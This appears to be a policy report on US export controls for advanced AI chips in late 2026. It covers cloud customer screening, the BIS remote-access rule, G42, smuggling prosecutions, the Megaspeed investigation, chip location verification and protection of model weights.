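Screening starts before the customer gets an account. The operator asks for registration documents, traces the company's ownership up to the ultimate parent, and checks all the names against the Entity List and other sanctions lists. It should also ask what the customer wants to compute and check whether the amount of computing requested makes sense, for example when a three-month-old company with six employees and no product asks for 5,000 chips.

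After that, the operator watches for signs that the answers were false. Engineers might log in mainly from China, for example, or a different company might pay the bills. A customer that said it was running a small service might keep every chip busy for two months.

BIS has advised companies to check where a customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, according to Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related to Artificial Intelligence*. The article also says data centers able to run more than 10 megawatts of advanced chips "merit additional scrutiny". Ten megawatts would power about 3,500 GB300s, at Just Security's ratio of 35,000 per 100 megawatts. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* lists other warning signs, including a buyer that has no evident need for large-scale computing or whose address is similar to that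 of a company on a restricted list.

The most obvious way to defeat these checks is to hide who owns the customer. The company in the Malaysian case had local directors and an offshore parent, and many offshore jurisdictions do not publish shareholders' names. The operator can demand the names, but a customer can name someone who holds the shares for another person. Ownership may also be hard to classify even when nobody lies. For example, a company with Chinese founders, investors and engineers may have moved its headquarters to Singapore for legitimate business reasons.

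Resale can hide who is using the chips. Suppose G42 rents 5,000 chips to a cloud reseller in London, which rents 1,000 of them to a company in Dubai that works for a developer in Beijing. G42's own customer is genuine and would pass an honest check. To find the developer, G42 would need a contract that makes each reseller screen its customers and show G42 the results. Even then, the screening would be only as reliable as the least careful company in the chain.

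Operators also have a limited view of what customers compute. They can usually measure how many chips are busy, how much power the chips draw and how much data moves between them, which may be enough to distinguish a large training run from a service that answers questions. But operators can't tell from these measurements whether the model is for drug discovery or missile design. To learn that, they would have to read the customer's data and code, and hospitals and banks choose a cloud provider partly because it promises not to do this.

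G42 has complained of losing customers to less strict competitors. A legal duty to screen customers would help operators like G42 if it also applied to those competitors.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Members of Congress wanted to fill the gap by changing the law. The Remote Access Security Act, introduced by Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items the way it regulates exports. The House of Representatives passed it by a large majority in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate.

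The bill would give BIS the power to require licenses for rentals, but would not itself ban any. BIS would still have to write a rule specifying which customers and chips needed a license. The bill's main advantage is that the government would no longer need to connect a rental to the export or transfer of a chip.

### From the August draft to the November rule

The administration meanwhile prepared a rule under BIS's existing powers. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described the draft reported in August 2026 as a cut-down version of Biden's AI Diffusion Rule and said industry might see it as soon as September. By November, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process who said the Commerce Department was finishing the rule.

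BIS released the rule in the middle of that month, and it took effect on November 19. It is an "interim final rule", so it already applies, but BIS may revise it after public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027. Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it.

BIS avoided the old problem by regulating the use of the chips and leaving the definition of an export alone. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to any foreign data center if it knows that the center will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies. The same applies to companies from Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, and to their foreign subsidiaries. (The rule uses the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence",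 following an executive order.)

The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data center imports chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a license. The data center's owner or operator must get that license. Data centers that already had such customers must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

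A rental becomes significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure the Diffusion Rule used for its national quotas. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or only about 200 to 300 GB300s, which fill three or four racks. INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Jakarta would be several times that threshold.

The limit applies to a single data center or to a group that shares work as one system, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing a large cluster on paper. A Chinese company could still try renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. This would be a poor way to train a large model, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly during training. It would work much better for running a finished model, since each site could run its own copy independently.

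BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, because it said they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption will be difficult to police, because a company can use many of the same chips to recommend videos by day and train a language model at night. An operator would have to monitor the work closely to tell the difference.

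The rule seems to leave out data centers inside the United States, since a chip that stays in the country is never exported. The Remote Access Security Act could also cover chips rented there.

### What the rule changes for G42

The November rule should apply to G42 because BIS put the new control in part 744 of its regulations, and the July Federal Register notice left that part in force for approved companies.

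G42 can therefore still import any number of chips without a license, but it should need one to rent more than three or four racks of GB300s to Chinese companies. From July 10 to November 19, it could probably have rented them more than that without a license. If it took on any large Chinese customers in that period, it has until February to get a license or stop serving them.

This does not fully restore what the old export licenses may have required. The earlier limits on Chinese users seem to have had no minimum size, at least in the reported terms of Microsoft's 2024 license, and no public account mentions an exception for recommender systems. BIS will also consider applications for Chinese rentals case by case, so it may approve some.

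Enforcement still depends largely on G42. The rule requires data centers to look into their customers' direct and indirect Chinese ownership, and an operator that ignores warning signs can be liable. But an operator fooled by a shell company may not have the "knowledge" that triggers the requirement. BIS would need G42's customer records to tell whether G42 was really fooled or had ignored warning signs.

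### Objections from companies and host countries

The second part of the rule matters more to Southeast Asia. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS says have a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporters file reports, which Stan says are monthly.

Singapore's government responded that it was a "trusted international business hub" and did not condone companies using their connection with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, went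 further in accepting the rule, saying data center operators should comply with it.

These are mild answers given the money involved. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, wrote that the crackdown could end the region's data center boom. The governments may have been careful because BIS also threatened to penalize countries that tolerate evasion, including with import restrictions and a worse position in the US export control system.

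Malaysian companies could fairly object that the US treats them more strictly than it treats G42. A Malaysian company with no Chinese customers now needs a license for its first advanced chip, while G42, which US intelligence reportedly linked to a transfer of missile technology, can buy thousands without one. The difference is partly justified by the far greater public evidence of Chinese companies using chips in Southeast Asia than in the UAE, but BIS has not published a comparison of the risks.

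Morrison Foerster advises cloud companies to consider commenting on the 12 million limit and on how BIS adds up linked data centers. An operator with several sites may have to separate the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest, which would leave some chips idle when demand shifts.

The firm also says BIS made "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centers that Chinese companies used remotely. Wiley reads US export controls as not barring data centers from providing such access before November 2026. An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions could face large costs if BIS later decides that some of those rentals were illegal.

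## Smuggling through other host countries and the enforcement dispute of late 2026

Smugglers have also moved American chips into China. Most of the routes that US prosecutors have described since 2025 run through Southeast Asia. By December 2026, US officials and lawmakers were arguing over whether the Commerce Department, which must also police G42's chips, had tried hard enough to stop the smuggling.

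### The prosecutions since 2025

In a November 2026 joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) said that under the Trump administration prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations. The defendants allegedly smuggled semiconductors worth billions of dollars. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four cases with 11 defendants, based on Justice Department announcements.

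| Case | Defendants include | What prosecutors say the defendants sent | Countries crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janford Realtor, Florida | Hon Ning Ho, Cham Li | 400 A100 chips; agents stopped another 50 H200s | Malaysia, Thailand |
| Hao Global, Texas | Alan Hao Hsu | $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | Not specified |
| Supermicro servers | Wally Liaw, Steven Chang, Willy Sun | $510 million of servers | Southeast Asia |
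| Earthmade Computer, California | Greg Lui | $300 million of servers | Malaysia |

Most of these figures are prosecutors' allegations that have not been proven in court. Hsu's case is an exception, because he and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025.

The alleged schemes are similar. A company in the United States buys the chips, false paperwork hides the real customer, and an intermediary in another country forwards the chips to China. Until November 2026, exporters generally needed no license to send advanced chips to Malaysia or Thailand, so a smuggler only had to make the first shipment look ordinary.

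The Supermicro case probably explains why the two departments spoke of billions. Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker, and two other men allegedly sold $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, but prosecutors trace only $510 million of that to China. Dennis's total of $974 million for the four cases is rough, because it adds the value of servers in some cases to the payments the defendants received in another.

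All four cases involve American companies or people who worked with them. Prosecutors can demand such companies' emails and bank records and can arrest people who live in the United States. They would have much less access to records and suspects if a reseller in Kuala Lumpur bought its servers from a distributor in Taiwan. The prosecutions are therefore better evidence of how smuggling works than of where most of it happens. None of the routes Dennis names passes through the UAE, but that is only slightly reassuring.

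### How many chips have reached China

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so all estimates are rough. In 2025, researchers at the think tank CNAS used press reports and other indirect evidence to estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

At about $40,000 for a chip and its share of the server, 140,000 chips would be worth $5.6 billion, nearly six times the total in the four prosecutions. The low end of the range would be worth only $400 million, less than the servers in the Supermicro case alone, so it seems too low for the smuggling that has happened since.

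A larger figure circulated in November 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) links to a summary of a report by the broadcaster YTN, which said at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips had reached Chinese companies. The chips supposedly went through a network linked to Alice Huang, a former chief executive of the Singapore company Megaspeed. YTN cited Reuters and The Information, so the number is third-hand, and the summary doesn't explain how it was calculated. The total might also include chips that Chinese companies rented without possessing them, and such rentals would usually have been legal.

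### What Megaspeed bought and what investigators suspected

Megaspeed rents out computing power from its data centers. According to YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026), trade records show that the company bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026. If most of that money was spent on AI servers at $40,000 a chip, it would have paid for around 120,000 chips. In November 2025, after years of negotiation, BIS allowed G42 to buy 35,000. A company like Megaspeed could buy far more without a license because its data centers were in countries where none was required.

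The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. Its agents suspected the company of smuggling Nvidia chips into China. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, according to the joint statement.

The trade records continue for eight months after that. The total does not show how much Megaspeed bought in those months, but Nvidia's list might not have stopped it from buying through resellers that already had the chips.

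Singapore had started its own investigation in February 2025, as the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) explains. Police suspected several companies of making false declarations when they bought servers. The servers had gone through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether someone had sent them on to another country. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but it can prosecute a buyer for fraud. Between February 2025 and July 2026, it charged four people and four companies with offenses including fraud over server purchases.

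BIS agents visited Megaspeed on June 24, 2025. The United States calls the visit an "enforcement action" in its statement, while the ministry calls it a voluntary check and says Singapore only then learned of the American interest in the company. Singapore police interviewed Alice Huang the same day and took her passport.

The police needed information from the United States, where the servers came from, to trace them. They asked Supermicro for it but got limited cooperation. Singapore raised the problem with US authorities in July 2025 and asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help several times from September. By November 2026, it had still received little help.

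In February 2026, Singapore police concluded that they had too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offense over the declarations, but found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. They gave her a stern warning, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. The US Justice Department had taken over the American investigation by then, but it is unclear whether it asked Singapore to keep her there.

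The ministry published this account while Singapore's reputation was under attack, so it had a reason to shift some blame to Washington. But its claims include dates and named agencies, and US officials could easily contradict them if they were false.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a statement on November 12, it said it had cooperated with BIS inspections and hired a US law firm to review its compliance with export controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). It also said Alice Huang had left the company on August 30, 2025, according to the Taiwanese article *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026). Neither the United States nor Singapore appeared to have charged Megaspeed by early December 2026, and Singapore was still investigating the company and six people.

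### Why the Commerce inquiry stopped

The investigation became a national scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to a relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. US officials believe she worked for Chinese intelligence, but Beijing denies this. The relationship matters to export policy mainly because it led people to ask whether Nvidia had interfered with the investigation of one of its customers.

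The New York Times reported on November 9 that Commerce's work had stopped suddenly in late 2025. According to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the agents about the case and told them that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. This alarmed the agents, because Kessler was their superior. Some officials thought his contact with Nvidia broke government procedure and could taint the case.

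The agents declined to meet Teter and forwarded his emails to Kessler. Kessler replied that they should handle the case strictly by the book, a Commerce official told the Times. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work, according to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026).

YAC News also reports that Teter called Kessler before he emailed the agents. Weeks after the call, someone at Commerce told investigators to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler. The investigators also received a separate order not to name Megaspeed in outside communications. Commerce has not said who gave the first order or whether either order slowed the case. Nvidia said Teter contacted the department to provide information, understand the rules and help stop illegal shipments.

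In their joint statement, the departments said that Justice took the lead in the criminal investigation after the June check at Megaspeed. They credited Lutnick's department with excellent work and did not mention Teter's email or the pause.

These accounts are mostly compatible. The Justice Department could have asked for the case because Teter's email had created a risk that a defense lawyer would call the investigation tainted. The Times' sources said that officials transferred the case quickly to protect it. On this reading, Nvidia's contact helped cause the transfer, but nobody ended the investigation to please Nvidia.

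The evidence does not rule out a worse explanation. An order to clear contact with Nvidia through a political appointee could have discouraged agents from asking the company hard questions, or it could have been a clumsy attempt to prevent more uncontrolled contacts. The most useful evidence would be the order itself, Kessler's notes of the phone call and the Justice Department's written request, if there was one.

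### The delay in blacklisting Megaspeed

Prosecutors often ask a regulator to pause while they build a criminal case, because separate interviews can alert suspects or produce conflicting testimony. That could explain why Commerce stopped questioning people. It is a less convincing explanation for why Commerce took until November 2026 to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, because a listing does not require a conviction and Commerce made this one while Justice was still investigating.

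Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused Lutnick's department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite warnings from other agencies. Two members of the administration came close to agreeing with her in public. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) records that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "Commerce has the pen" during the dispute over the listing. Three days later, President Trump said of Lutnick, "He might have delayed it," though neither remark explains why he would have.

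On November 23, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in chip diversion, without saying that any had occurred.

*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) reports that the filing came hours after Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang, who had resigned less than two weeks earlier. BIS shares such decisions with the State, Defense and Energy departments, and the agencies may have been discussing the listing for months, so the timing alone does not show that publicity drove the decision.

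The listing also hurts Megaspeed less than it would have in 2025, because Nvidia had already stopped selling to it and Megaspeed had most or all of its $4.8 billion of equipment. BIS can make it hard for Megaspeed to get spare parts and new chips, but it cannot easily force anyone to return chips already delivered.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the next day that his government was working with the United States on export enforcement and still checking whether Megaspeed had broken Singapore law (Wong Pei Ting, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*).

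### Nvidia's halt to shipments

Besides refusing one customer, Nvidia told manufacturers to halt deliveries of Nvidia-based servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, the Financial Times reported on November 26. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) adds that server makers such as Dell and Supermicro told buyers that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship.

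The halt may be ordinary compliance. BIS had begun requiring licenses for these countries the week before, and manufacturers need time to apply and to work out which buyers are exempt. The Financial Times' sources did not know whether the halt was temporary. If it lasts, much of the harm will fall on honest customers, because a Malaysian hospital group would lose its orders just as a smuggler's front company would.

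The halt also shows how much control Nvidia has over who gets its chips. It was able to stop shipments by several manufacturers to four countries within about a week of the new rule, even though it doesn't build most of the servers itself. Regulators therefore have good reason to want Nvidia's help, but also to keep the company at a distance when they investigate its customers, because Nvidia earns money from the sales they are questioning.

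### Claims that cases died inside Commerce

The complaints soon went beyond Megaspeed. On November 16, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* reported that some former officials described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick and alleged that the department had failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling.

CBS News published a second investigation, *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, on December 3. Dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China almost stopped in 2025, according to passages quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). One former official said, "Cases died inside Commerce." Insiders alleged that Commerce investigators became so frustrated by interference from Lutnick and others that year that they began passing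 cases to the FBI.

These are allegations by insiders, some of whom have left the department and may dislike the people who run it. But the insiders describe a pattern across dozens of cases, which would be harder to explain as a misunderstanding than the Megaspeed emails. The FBI's files could show whether Commerce agents started bringing it more cases in 2025 and what reasons they gave.

Commerce had already rejected similar criticism in November, when a BIS spokesman told reporters that the bureau handles all enforcement "strictly by the book" and that enforcement was at an all-time high. The joint statement cites as evidence the 17 defendants and an eighteen-fold rise in financial penalties compared with the Biden administration.

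The numbers do not show which side is right. The penalties cover all export control cases, not just chips, and one or two large settlements could account for most of the increase. Because Justice, not Commerce, brings criminal charges, the number of defendants is consistent both with Commerce's claim of vigorous enforcement and with the insiders' claim that agents had to take their cases elsewhere. Annual counts of the chip investigations that Commerce opened, closed and referred would be more informative, and the department could publish them without naming suspects.

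Both parties in Congress are looking into the matter. In early November, the Republican chairs of the House committees on China, foreign affairs and intelligence asked Jensen Huang to attend a closed briefing. Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* reported that later that month, after Huang had resigned, the senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees opened an investigation of the administration's dealings with Nvidia. Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026) reported that Democrats want to know whether the company's contacts with officials influenced the Megaspeed case.

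Huang has since appeared at a Senate hearing, and Lutnick is scheduled to testify about Nvidia on December 17, according to CBS News. Democrats are in the minority and usually cannot force witnesses to hand over documents, so the outcome will depend largely on Republicans. Some Republicans were concerned about Megaspeed well before the scandal. In October 2025, Senator Tom Cotton asked Commerce to investigate the diversion allegations, about when the department's own inquiry was coming to a halt.

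### Many small resellers or one state-linked operator

Chips in Southeast Asia often pass through several companies before anyone uses them. In the Singapore investigation, the seller was in the United States, the buyers' paperwork was in Singapore and the servers went to Malaysia, so police in any one country could see only part of the chain. A reseller can also close and reopen under another name, which is perhaps why BIS listed seven companies at once.

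G42 is much easier to watch. It will keep tens of thousands of chips in a few large buildings where inspectors can count them, and it can't move a five-gigawatt campus or disguise it as another kind of business. If G42 wanted to ship chips to China, diverting them through one of the UAE's ports before they reached the campus would probably work better than taking them out of its data centers.

The UAE also has small traders, and G42's good conduct would be little evidence of theirs. But most companies in the country still need licenses for advanced chips, so a reseller in Dubai faces stricter rules than a similar company in Malaysia did before November 2026.

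Punishing G42 would be harder than punishing Megaspeed. Listing Megaspeed did the United States very little harm, but listing G42 would disrupt Microsoft's investment and the Stargate UAE project, and it would anger a government that helped Washington in the war with Iran. Emirati leaders know this, so they may reasonably doubt that Washington would list G42 for anything less than a spectacular violation.

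The people in charge are also harder to investigate in the UAE. Singapore police could take the passport of Megaspeed's chief executive while they investigated. Police in Abu Dhabi seem very unlikely to do the same to Sheikh Tahnoon, the president's brother. Singapore's courts have cases against eight people and companies over servers and related offenses, but there is no known Emirati investigation of G42.

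The United States has milder penalties for G42 than the Entity List. It could slow the delivery of new chips by restoring the license requirement, refuse to renew the company's approval in April 2027, or demand that particular managers leave. These threats are more believable because they would do less damage to American companies, but they work only if officials are willing to carry them out.

### The exporter's willingness to investigate

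A host company has less reason to obey the rules if the exporting government rarely follows up on violations. Suppose an operator could earn $50 million from a forbidden deal but would lose $1 billion if Washington punished it. The deal would not be worth the risk if the chance of punishment were above 5 percent. If US agencies detected one in five such deals and always acted on what they found, the chance would be 20 percent. If they dropped nine out of ten of those cases, it would fall to 2 percent, and the deal would be worth the risk even though the host was no less honest and the inspections were no worse.

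G42 would lose far more than $1 billion if it could never buy another American chip, so only very weak enforcement would make a deliberate violation attractive. Weak enforcement would do more to encourage carelessness, because a manager who expects no one to ask about a doubtful customer has little reason to spend money checking who owns it.

Lutnick and Kessler, the two officials at the center of the Megaspeed dispute, also have the most authority over G42. Lutnick approves Emirati companies for license-free chips, and Kessler's bureau would investigate any violations. If the insiders are right about 2025, a BIS agent with evidence against G42 would have had reason to expect trouble even without the World Liberty connection. By the department's account, its agents could pursue such a case normally.

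Singapore's police investigated Megaspeed without being asked, then waited more than a year for American help that mostly did not come. A host government that wants to stop diversion often needs sales records, serial numbers and emails that only American companies have. The UAE would need the same help to trace a missing server, and Emirati officials who followed the Singapore case might wonder whether they would get it.

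## Ways to check a host and protect models, up to December 2026

Singapore's police needed American sales records because they were tracing servers long after delivery. Regular checks would reveal much sooner that chips had left a data center. Other checks deal with rented chips, copied models and departing engineers, but they work less well. The table roughly rates how much each check helps.

| Check | Chips shipped to a rival | Chips rented to a rival | Model weights copied | Know-how passed on |
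|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Strong | None | None | None |
| Location verification | Strong, if chips must report | None | None | None |
| Customer screening and usage logs | None | Partial | Slight | None |
| Encryption and protected hardware | None | None | Partial | None |
| Limits on staff access | Slight | Slight | Partial | Partial |
| Staff vetting | Slight | Slight | Partial | Slight |

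### Counting chips on site

An inspector who counted 490 racks of GB300s a day would need ten working days to cover the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus and ten weeks to cover all five.

She could save most of that time by checking a random sample. If 1 percent of the full campus's racks were missing and she checked 300, the chance of finding all 300 in place would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. She would therefore have about a 95 percent chance of detecting the theft with less than a day's work. If only 0.1 percent were missing, which is still about 1,750 chips, her chance with the same sample size would fall to about 26 percent.

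Sampling works only if the inspector picks the racks herself from a complete list of serial numbers. She should also check the identity of some of the chips electronically, because a thief could leave empty cases or older servers in the racks.

It is unclear how many people BIS has for this work. The Federal Register notice that eased export controls on the UAE mentions an "Export Control Officer presence" there but doesn't give the number of officers or site visits. It also describes the UAE as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East, so the officers have a lot of cargo to monitor besides AI servers.

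The officers' right to enter is uncertain too. The license conditions that G42 showed CSIS included inspections, but those conditions have probably lapsed. G42 has good reason to let officers in before BIS reconsiders its approval in April 2027, but that incentive doesn't settle how often they can come or how much notice they must give, as a written right of entry would.

An operator who is warned of an inspection can hide things. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. This matters more for finding forbidden equipment than for finding missing chips, because with a week's warning a company could remove a Huawei router but could hardly obtain 17,500 replacement GB300s.

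Suppliers can also check on their customers. Nvidia said on November 30, 2026 that it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to confirm that its products were still there, and Microsoft has a contractual right to audit G42's use of its technology. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expects Nvidia to pay more attention to such checks in the Gulf. Nvidia can demand entry as a condition of the next sale, though it also earns money from that sale. BIS can no longer set that condition for each shipment to G42.

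### Location verification by signal delay

Location verification can detect a missing chip without a visit. It relies on the limited speed of signals, which travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. A check would work like this:

1. A trusted server at a known place in Abu Dhabi sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its manufacturer put inside it, and returns the signature.
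3. The server confirms that the signature comes from that particular chip and measures how long the exchange took.
4. The server multiplies the time in milliseconds by 100 to get the greatest possible distance in kilometers. (The figure is 100, not 200, because the signal has to travel both ways.)

A chip that answers within 2 milliseconds is at most 200 kilometers away. Shenzhen is more than 5,000 kilometers from Abu Dhabi, so a chip there would need more than 50 milliseconds to answer a server in Abu Dhabi. The random number prevents anyone from preparing answers in advance, and the signature prevents a different machine nearby from answering for the chip.

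The check gives only a maximum distance to the chip. A slow network can make the chip look farther away than it is, by 100 kilometers for every extra millisecond, but not nearer. Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, says officials "can rule out that the chip is further away." Someone trying to cheat could make the chip look somewhat nearer by using microwave links, which carry signals about 50% faster than fiber. A cautious official would therefore treat a 2-millisecond response as proof that the chip is less than 300 kilometers away.

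With several servers, the chip must be where all the circles overlap. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research indicating that fewer than 500 servers could locate chips worldwide with good accuracy. It also quotes a former Intel firmware engineer who thinks Nvidia could add location verification with a fairly simple software update, because the chips already have the necessary hardware.

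Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for its use, estimates about 50 miles. Neither is precise enough to tell neighboring data centers apart, but both are more than enough to show that a server has moved from Abu Dhabi to China, whose nearest border is more than 2,000 kilometers away. Detecting a move from Thailand to China would be harder, because northern Thailand is less than 200 kilometers from the Chinese border.

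A smuggler can defeat the location check by keeping a stolen chip offline. A chip that stops responding is a warning sign, but someone still has to find out whether it was stolen, broke down or was switched off by the operator. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore presents location data as a way for regulators to focus their investigations and find missing chips.

More ambitiously, a government could try to extract a chip's secret key and install it in a machine in Abu Dhabi. That machine could then respond to checks in place of the real chip, which would be in Shenzhen. This would be difficult to do for thousands of chips because each has its own key.

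Like a count of racks, the method also reveals nothing about who is using a chip.

### What Nvidia has deployed

In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* reported that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in, and that customers could choose whether to install it. A year later, after the Megaspeed scandal, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence.

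Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence uses data from servers and the delay in their communications to check whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The tool is free and open source, so outsiders can look for hidden functions. It also monitors the machines' health, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Richard Rudometkin, an executive at an Illinois server company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval for chips.

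Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 chips. The 2025 draft deal would have given the UAE five times that many each year. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to an operator that refuses.

The tool should work on G42's GB300s because they belong to Blackwell, one of two Nvidia chip generations for which it supports the signed reports. Core42 rents chips to outside customers, so it is probably a neocloud in Nvidia's sense.

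But the requirement does not cover Microsoft, Oracle or other American companies, which were to get most of the UAE's advanced chips under the draft deal. The best argument for exempting them is that US authorities can reach their managers and records in the United States. But location verification is cheap, and a thief could also steal servers from an American company's data center in the UAE.

Operators run Fleet Intelligence themselves and use its results in BIS audits. Nvidia has not said whether BIS will see the results at other times. If BIS sees them only during audits, a missing server might go unnoticed for months, until the next audit.

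### Keeping model weights secret from the host

An owner can encrypt a model's weights while they are stored on a disk or sent over a network. But the chip normally has to work with unencrypted weights when the model runs, which causes the problem that Brad Smith of Microsoft described in 2024.

The main partial solution is hardware-protected processing, also called confidential computing. The owner sends encrypted weights to Abu Dhabi but keeps the decryption key. The chip produces a signed report identifying itself and the software it is running. If the report is satisfactory, the owner releases the key, and the chip decrypts the weights inside a protected area designed to be unreadable to the data center's administrators. Nvidia's chips have such features, and Reuters reported that Nvidia's location software uses them.

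This can stop a curious administrator, but a host has physical control of the machine. Its engineers could open a server, attach probes to the wiring or disturb the power supply to cause errors they could exploit. They could also spend months in a laboratory looking for a flaw in one server. The owner could stop releasing keys if it became suspicious, but it could not recover weights that someone had already extracted.

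Like the encryption in Core42's cloud service, protected hardware would also hide a Chinese customer's work from a US inspector.

Owners can also slow a thief by limiting how fast data can leave the protected machines. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. At a gigabyte per second, copying it would take about 17 minutes. If the owner allowed only a megabyte per second, which is still a great deal of text, copying would take more than 11 days and a monitoring system would have a better chance of detecting it.

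Restricting staff access is a simpler protection. An owner can let only a few of its own employees handle the weights, record everything they do and require two people to approve each sensitive change. These rules are harder to follow in a war. After a missile strike, repair crews may need to enter quickly, and someone has to account for every damaged disk. Just Security reported in July that Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the UAE had been offline since early March.

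The surest way to protect a model's weights is to keep them in the United States. An American company could run its best models in Virginia and let Emirati users reach them over the internet. Virginia is about 11,000 kilometers from Abu Dhabi, so the distance would add at least 110 milliseconds to each exchange, which someone using a chatbot would hardly notice. But the company would have to find the electricity in the United States, and the UAE might not let its hospitals send patient records abroad. The company could compromise by using the chips in Abu Dhabi for models that would do less harm if someone stole them.

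### RAND's security levels

In 2024, researchers at RAND proposed five levels of security for model weights, based on the strongest attackers that a company could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking organizations |
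| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND considered level 5 unachievable at the time. Nobody appears to have published a rating of G42's data centers on this scale. The center that CSIS researchers toured had normal commercial security, which would probably reach level 2 or perhaps 3, but keeping out Chinese intelligence would take level 4 or 5.

A data center that reached level 4 in Virginia might not reach it in Abu Dhabi with the same equipment, because the Emirati government could order its own officials into the building.

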